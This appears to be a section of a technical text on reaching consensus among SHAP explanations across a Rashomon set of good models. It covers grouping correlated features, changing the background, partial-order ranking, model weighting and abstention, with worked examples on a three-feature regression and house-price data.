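### Diagnosing the disagreement

The analyst can check the statements in the usual order, starting with the sign of the gap. If the good models disagree about that sign, the prediction is probably close to the background average, and a different background may help. If they agree on the gap but not on the signs of some attributions, those features may be correlated with others that can replace them, and grouping the correlated features may help. If they disagree only on rankings, there may be nothing to fix, because two features with similar attributions should often stay unranked. The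 signs still show which way each feature moved the prediction.

The share of surviving statements is a poor guide here, because with many features it can be almost as low when the models agree on every sign as when they disagree about the gap.

The analyst can check whether correlated features are responsible by sampling models from the edge of the Rashomon set and plotting one feature's attribution against the other's. Laberge did this in the 2024 thesis for garage area and the number of cars the garage holds, two features in the house-price data. Models that relied more on one relied less on the other. The same happens in the three-feature regression, where features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9 and their coefficients have a correlation of −0.9 across the Rashomon set.

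### Grouping correlated features

Since the data often determine the joint effect of two correlated features much better than their separate effects, the analyst can treat the two as a single feature, so that SHAP replaces both background values at once. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, define the attribution of a group by putting groups in place of single features in the usual Shapley formula. With K groups, the attribution of group g is

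φ_g = Σ [ |T|! (K − |T| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(T ∪ g) − v(T) ].

The sum runs over all sets T of other groups, |T| is the number of groups in T, and v(T) is the expected prediction when the features in T have the values of the case being explained.

In a linear model, a group's attribution is the sum of its features' attributions. For features 1 and 2 in the three-feature regression, this sum is 1.8, and its sign has a breaking tolerance of 3.08, compared with 0.190 and 0.122 for the two features separately. The group ranks above feature 3 until the sign of feature 3 breaks at 0.090. At a tolerance of 5%, all three remaining statements survive:

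| Excess tolerance | Statements left with separate features, out of 6 | Statements left with 1 and 2 grouped, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 3 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 |
| 20% | 0 | 1 |

At 5%, grouping features 1 and 2 raises the share of surviving statements from 67% to 100% but tells the reader nothing new. If both features raise the prediction and feature 1 alone outranks feature 3, the two together must also raise the prediction and outrank feature 3. Grouping even loses information here, because the reader no longer learns that each feature has a positive effect. It adds information only when the separate signs no longer survive, as at 20%. With a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.9, this already happens at 5%, where only the sign of feature 3 survives without grouping and all three statements survive with it.

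The share is therefore a bad way to choose between groupings. If an analyst put all the features into one group, only one statement would be left, about the sign of the gap, and the share would be 100% whenever the models agreed on it.

Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by practical meaning, such as all those that describe a house's location, or by statistical dependence. They say there is no gold standard and that trying several groupings may be informative. Grouping by dependence is better for restoring consensus. For example, if we group features 1 and 3, which are uncorrelated, the group's sign holds up to a tolerance of 0.27, but its lead over feature 2 fails at 0.012. At a tolerance of 5%, two of the three statements survive, the same share as without grouping.

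Grouping correlated features can also make the sign of an attribution less robust for individual cases. In one case, features 1 and 3 are 0.2 above their means and feature 2 is 0.2 below its mean. Feature 1 raises the prediction by 0.20 and feature 2 lowers it by 0.16, so the group's attribution is only 0.04. Its sign holds only up to a tolerance of 0.002, while the separate signs would have held up to 0.190 and 0.122. If the features are normally distributed, features 1 and 2 lie on opposite sides of their means in about one case in seven.

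When features interact, a group's attribution may differ from the sum of its features' attributions. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two are equal if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Suppose a model multiplies three features, all equal to 1 in the case being explained and 0 in the background. Each feature has an attribution of 1/3, so adding the first two gives 2/3 and ranks the pair above the third feature. If the analyst treats the pair as a group, the group formula gives a tie, with 1/2 for the group and 1/2 for the third feature. The analyst therefore has to recompute the attributions after grouping, unless the model is additive.

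Grouping correlated features, unlike removing one of them, keeps the original models and makes clear that the analyst can report only the features' joint effect. In the three-feature regression, removing feature 2 raises the attribution of feature 1 from 1.0 to 1.72, and all the remaining statements survive a tolerance of 5%. But the lowest loss rises by 12%, so none of the models behind this explanation would have been in the original Rashomon set at 5%. Readers would also credit feature 1 with an effect that partly belongs to feature 2.

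### Changing the background

When the models disagree about the gap, the analyst can instead compare the case with a different background. The case just described has a gap of only 0.10, whose sign breaks at a tolerance of 0.012, so no statements survive at 5%. If the analyst compares it with a background of cases that average one unit below the mean on every feature, the gap grows to 2.20 and its sign holds up to 1.47. Four of the six statements then survive at 5%: the three signs and the ranking of feature 1 above feature 3.

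These statements, however, compare the case with a different group. Feature 2 lowers the prediction by 0.16 relative to the population average but raises it by 0.64 relative to the new background. Both attributions are correct, because the case is slightly below average on feature 2 but well above the cases in the new background. An analyst who changes the background should state the new comparison next to the explanation and not compare the new attributions with those of cases explained against the old background.

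With linear models, changing the background cannot resolve disagreement about the sign of an attribution. That sign depends on the sign of the coefficient and on whether the case is above or below the background mean. Moving the mean can reverse the attribution's sign in all the models at once, but their coefficients will still differ in sign. If the gap is already secure, changing the background may make some rankings clearer but otherwise helps little.

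### Both remedies on the house prices

Laberge's thesis tests both remedies on the house prices. Laberge kept 19 of the data's 79 features, all of them numerical, unrelated to time and not exact combinations of one another. Three pairs were still highly correlated: garage area and capacity; the finished share of the basement and its number of full bathrooms; and the number of bedrooms and the total number of rooms above ground. Laberge kept these pairs to study their effect. The tolerance was an RMSE of 0.1444, from a capture bound based on simulated noise.

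Small changes to this tolerance made little difference to the share of statements that survived, but that share was rather small. Treating each of the three pairs of features as a single feature increased the median share across the houses. Part of the increase is automatic, because going from 19 features to 16 reduces the number of possible statements from 190 to 136.

One of the cheapest houses sold for $40,000, while the good models predicted between $70,000 and $100,000. All these predictions were below the average, but an explanation only describes why the prediction is low, not why the house sold for even less. Without grouping, only four of the 19 features remained: overall quality, overall condition, and the areas of the first and second floors. They allow at most ten of the 190 possible statements. In the best model, the poor quality lowered the predicted logarithm of the price by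 0.208, which lowered the predicted price by about 19%. The small first floor lowered the predicted price by about 17%.

Before grouping, no feature of the garage or basement appeared in the explanation, because the sign of each one varied across the good models. After grouping, the garage as a whole lowered the price in every good model, by about 6% in the best one, and the basement as a whole also lowered it in every good model. Neither statement follows from those that survived before grouping. The bedrooms and total rooms stayed out of the explanation even as a group, so grouping does not always produce agreement.

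Global importance showed the same pattern. Without grouping, the same four features were the only ones that every good model relied on, and grouping added the garage and the basement. A good model can omit either of the two garage features but not both, so a buyer who read only the ungrouped results might wrongly conclude that it needs no information about garages.

The good models agreed on the sign of the gap for 68% of the 1,460 houses. The other houses mostly had predictions close to the average. Laberge compared these houses with a new background, the quarter of houses with the lowest predicted prices, and the models then agreed on the sign for 97% of them. That left about 14 houses that the method could not explain against either background.

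This is a large improvement, but the question has changed for nearly a third of the houses. Their owners learn why their house costs more than a cheap one, which is easier to explain than why it costs slightly more or less than average. The models still disagree about the original question, and there may be little to explain if a house's price is almost exactly average.

### Accepting less than full agreement

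If grouping and a new background still leave too few statements, the analyst could keep those that hold in most good models instead of all of them. The main technical difficulty is that majority agreement, unlike full agreement, can produce circular rankings, as when three models rank three features 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2.

Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Partial Orders*, offer a way to lower the required agreement without creating cycles. They rank cases or labels instead of features, but their procedure works for any items:

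1. Train k models on bootstrap samples of the data and let each one rank the items.
2. For each pair, calculate P(a, b), the share of models that rank a above b.
3. Set R(a, b) to P(a, b), then allow for indirect routes. If the route through a third item c is stronger, meaning that both R(a, c) and R(c, b) are larger than R(a, b), raise R(a, b) to the smaller of the two. Repeat until nothing changes.
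4. For each pair, take the smaller of R(a, b) and R(b, a), and find the largest of these values over all pairs. Report that a ranks above b if R(a, b) exceeds it.

The result is the lowest level of agreement at which the rankings, including those implied by chains of other rankings, contain no cycle. For the three models above, every R(a, b) equals 2/3, so no ranking exceeds this limit and the procedure returns no rankings.

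Laberge's thesis raises two objections to using this procedure for explanations. First, the required level of agreement would differ from one prediction to the next, so the same arrow could mean different things in two diagrams. Second, because the procedure fills in chains, a path between two features does not show that the required share of models agrees on their order.

The second problem can be severe. Suppose four of ten models rank three features 1-2-3, three rank them 3-1-2 and three rank them 2-3-1. Seven models place 1 above 2, seven place 2 above 3, and six place 3 above 1. Requiring 60% agreement gives a cycle, so the procedure raises the threshold to 70%. It then reports the order 1-2-3, which implies that feature 1 ranks above feature 3, although six of the ten models rank 3 above 1.

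A lack of cycles is also weak evidence that a ranking is right. In the earlier example of four neural networks, three rank x2 above x1 and one does the opposite. No cycle is possible there, so the same rule would rank x2 above x1 and repeat the averaging methods' mistake.

Cheng and colleagues could check how often their rankings were right because they knew the true classes of the cases they ranked. On 16 data sets, abstaining never made the reported rankings less accurate on average, but the benefit varied. The procedure compared about 58% of the pairs in both a sonar data set and a breast-cancer data set. The share of correct comparisons rose from 79% to 84% on the sonar data, but by less than one percentage point on the breast-cancer data. Requiring more agreement generally increased accuracy and left more pairs unranked. An analyst who explains a model cannot use accuracy to choose how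 much agreement to require, because the true order of the features is unknown.

In a later paper, Cheng, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Label Ranking with Partial Abstention based on Thresholded Probabilistic Models*, avoid cycles by fitting a probability distribution to the rankings first. One such distribution, the Plackett-Luce model, gives each item a positive strength v, and the probability that a ranks above b is

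v_a / (v_a + v_b).

If this probability exceeds a threshold of at least one half for a over b and for b over c, then v_a is larger than v_b by at least some factor, and v_b is larger than v_c by at least the same factor, so the probability for a over c must exceed the threshold too. The comparisons therefore never form a cycle, and the analyst doesn't have to add any to complete a chain. However, the analyst has to assume that one number per feature can describe how the models disagree. If three models disagree in a circle, the best fit makes all the features equally strong.

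A simpler safeguard is to fix a high required level of agreement for all predictions. In a cycle of m features, each model can agree with at most m − 1 of the m rankings, so requiring more than (m − 1)/m agreement on every ranking makes the cycle impossible. With 20 features, any level above 95% rules out all cycles. A high level also keeps agreement high on rankings implied by a chain of others. If 99% of models agree on each of two linked rankings, at least 98% agree on the ranking they imply.

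Others prefer to combine all the good explanations into one. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues that the combined explanation is more reliable than any single one. Li's motivating example uses 10,000 simulated credit scores that depend on four features through a known linear formula. Five types of model, all with low errors, gave somewhat different SHAP importances. All five ranked recent credit inquiries first and the length of the credit history second, but they split three to two on whether credit utilisation matters more than the number of delinquencies.

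The majority correctly ranked utilisation higher, since its true importance is 25 and the other feature's is 24. Requiring full consensus would have left the two unranked. But if each model had ordered these features at random, the majority would still have been right half the time, so this result is no evidence that majority votes are reliable for such close comparisons. Leaving the two unranked would also lose little information, because they are almost equally important.

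### When 999 models agree and one does not

The case for ignoring the models that disagree is much stronger when 999 of 1,000 good models agree. Laberge and colleagues still abstain in this case, partly to avoid cycles. But at 99.9% agreement, a cycle would need at least 1,000 features, so this reason matters little in most applications.

Their other argument is that the tolerance already defines which models are good, so the dissenting model is as legitimate as the rest. The obvious objection is that a model's legitimacy then depends entirely on the tolerance. A single model can rule out a statement if its loss is just below the limit, but it has no effect if its loss is just above. If the analyst chose the limit by convention, as with the 5% rule, it is hard to see why such a small difference in loss should decide whether the statement survives.

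However, the ratio of 999 to one is also hard to interpret without a reason to count each model equally. Many of the models may be duplicates. A decision tree that predicts a positive outcome only if six conditions are all true can check them in 720 orders without changing any prediction or SHAP attribution. If 720 trees agree and one disagrees, the analyst may have found only two distinct models. Semenova and colleagues make the weighting explicit by defining the size of a Rashomon set with a prior, which gives each model a weight before anyone sees the data. Counting models is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

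*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* gives more weight to models that remain good across many resampled data sets, since a model that is good in only a few of them may have a low loss by chance. But for models with continuous parameters, the method usually relies on ordinary volumes in parameter space, so describing the same models with different parameters could change the answer.

With a model of the noise, one can instead weight each model by how probable it makes the data. In the three-feature regression with 500 examples, normal noise of variance 1 and equal prior weights, a model's weight is proportional to

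exp(−500 × excess loss / 2).

A model at the 5% limit then has only about four millionths of the weight of the best one. The choice of weighting changes how much support a ranking seems to have:

| How models count | Agreement on 1 above 2 | Agreement on 2 above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally by volume, within a tolerance of 5% | 65% | 99.2% |
| By the probability of the data | 84% | 99.9996% |

Requiring full consensus at a 5% tolerance drops both rankings, even though their levels of agreement differ greatly whether models are weighted by volume or by the probability of the data. The volumes do not depend on the number of examples. If the estimates stayed the same with 5,000 examples, agreement on the first ranking would remain at 65% by volume but would rise to 99.9% when weighted by the probability of the data.

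Whether one dissenting model should be enough to withhold a statement therefore depends on how the analyst set the tolerance. A capture bound requires full consensus, because the dissenting model could be the best-in-class model, and the guarantee covers only statements that hold for every model in the set. A tolerance set as a percentage has no such guarantee. If the analyst can also defend a model of the noise, weighting each model by the probability it gives the data is a better basis for ignoring dissent than counting models. Laberge likewise considers imperfect consensus worth pursuing, especially for Bayesian methods, which supply such weights. Without a defensible weighting, the safest course is to abstain, describe the dissenting model and report its loss, so readers can judge how seriously to take it.

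### When to lower the tolerance and when to report nothing

Some reasons for lowering the tolerance don't depend on which statements the analyst wants to keep. The analyst may have applied a percentage meant for the RMSE to the wrong scale, or used a loose capture bound when a tighter one gives the same confidence. New data can also justify a lower tolerance if the rule depends on the sample size, as likelihood-based bounds do. These reasons would be just as good if the new tolerance removed the statements the analyst hoped to save. That isn't true of lowering the tolerance because a favoured ranking is missing, which also increases the risk of a false result.

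Another legitimate reason is that the explanation was always meant to describe one deployed model. In that case, the analyst should explain only that model. This applies to loan denials, since the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for them, as Li points out.

Lowering the tolerance may not restore much agreement. On image data, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* found that the average similarity of the networks' attributions hardly changed with the tolerance. The networks closest to the best one differed about as much as those further away. Average similarity is not the same as consensus, and lowering the tolerance can never remove a statement. But an analyst who saw this pattern would probably have to exclude nearly all the networks to recover many statements, which would only hide the disagreement.

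An empty explanation is the right result when the explanations of good models are incompatible and no sensible grouping or comparison resolves the conflict. But a high enough tolerance will produce an empty explanation for any data set. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues note that a ranking method can avoid all mistakes by never ranking anything. A useful check is whether the Rashomon set contains a model that predicts the average for everyone, because then no statement about the features can survive.

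If a model that always predicts the average belongs to the set, either the features predict very little or the tolerance is too high. A significance test of the whole regression can help distinguish the two. For the house prices, predicting the average gives a test RMSE of 0.426, about three times the tolerance of 0.1444, so if the explanation there had been empty, the cause would have been disagreement among models that predict fairly well.

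An analyst whose diagram is blank can still report some results. In the three-feature regression at a tolerance of 20%, they can state that the prediction is well above average and that features 1 and 2 together raise it. They can also publish two good models that divide this effect differently between the two features, to show readers what the data don't determine.
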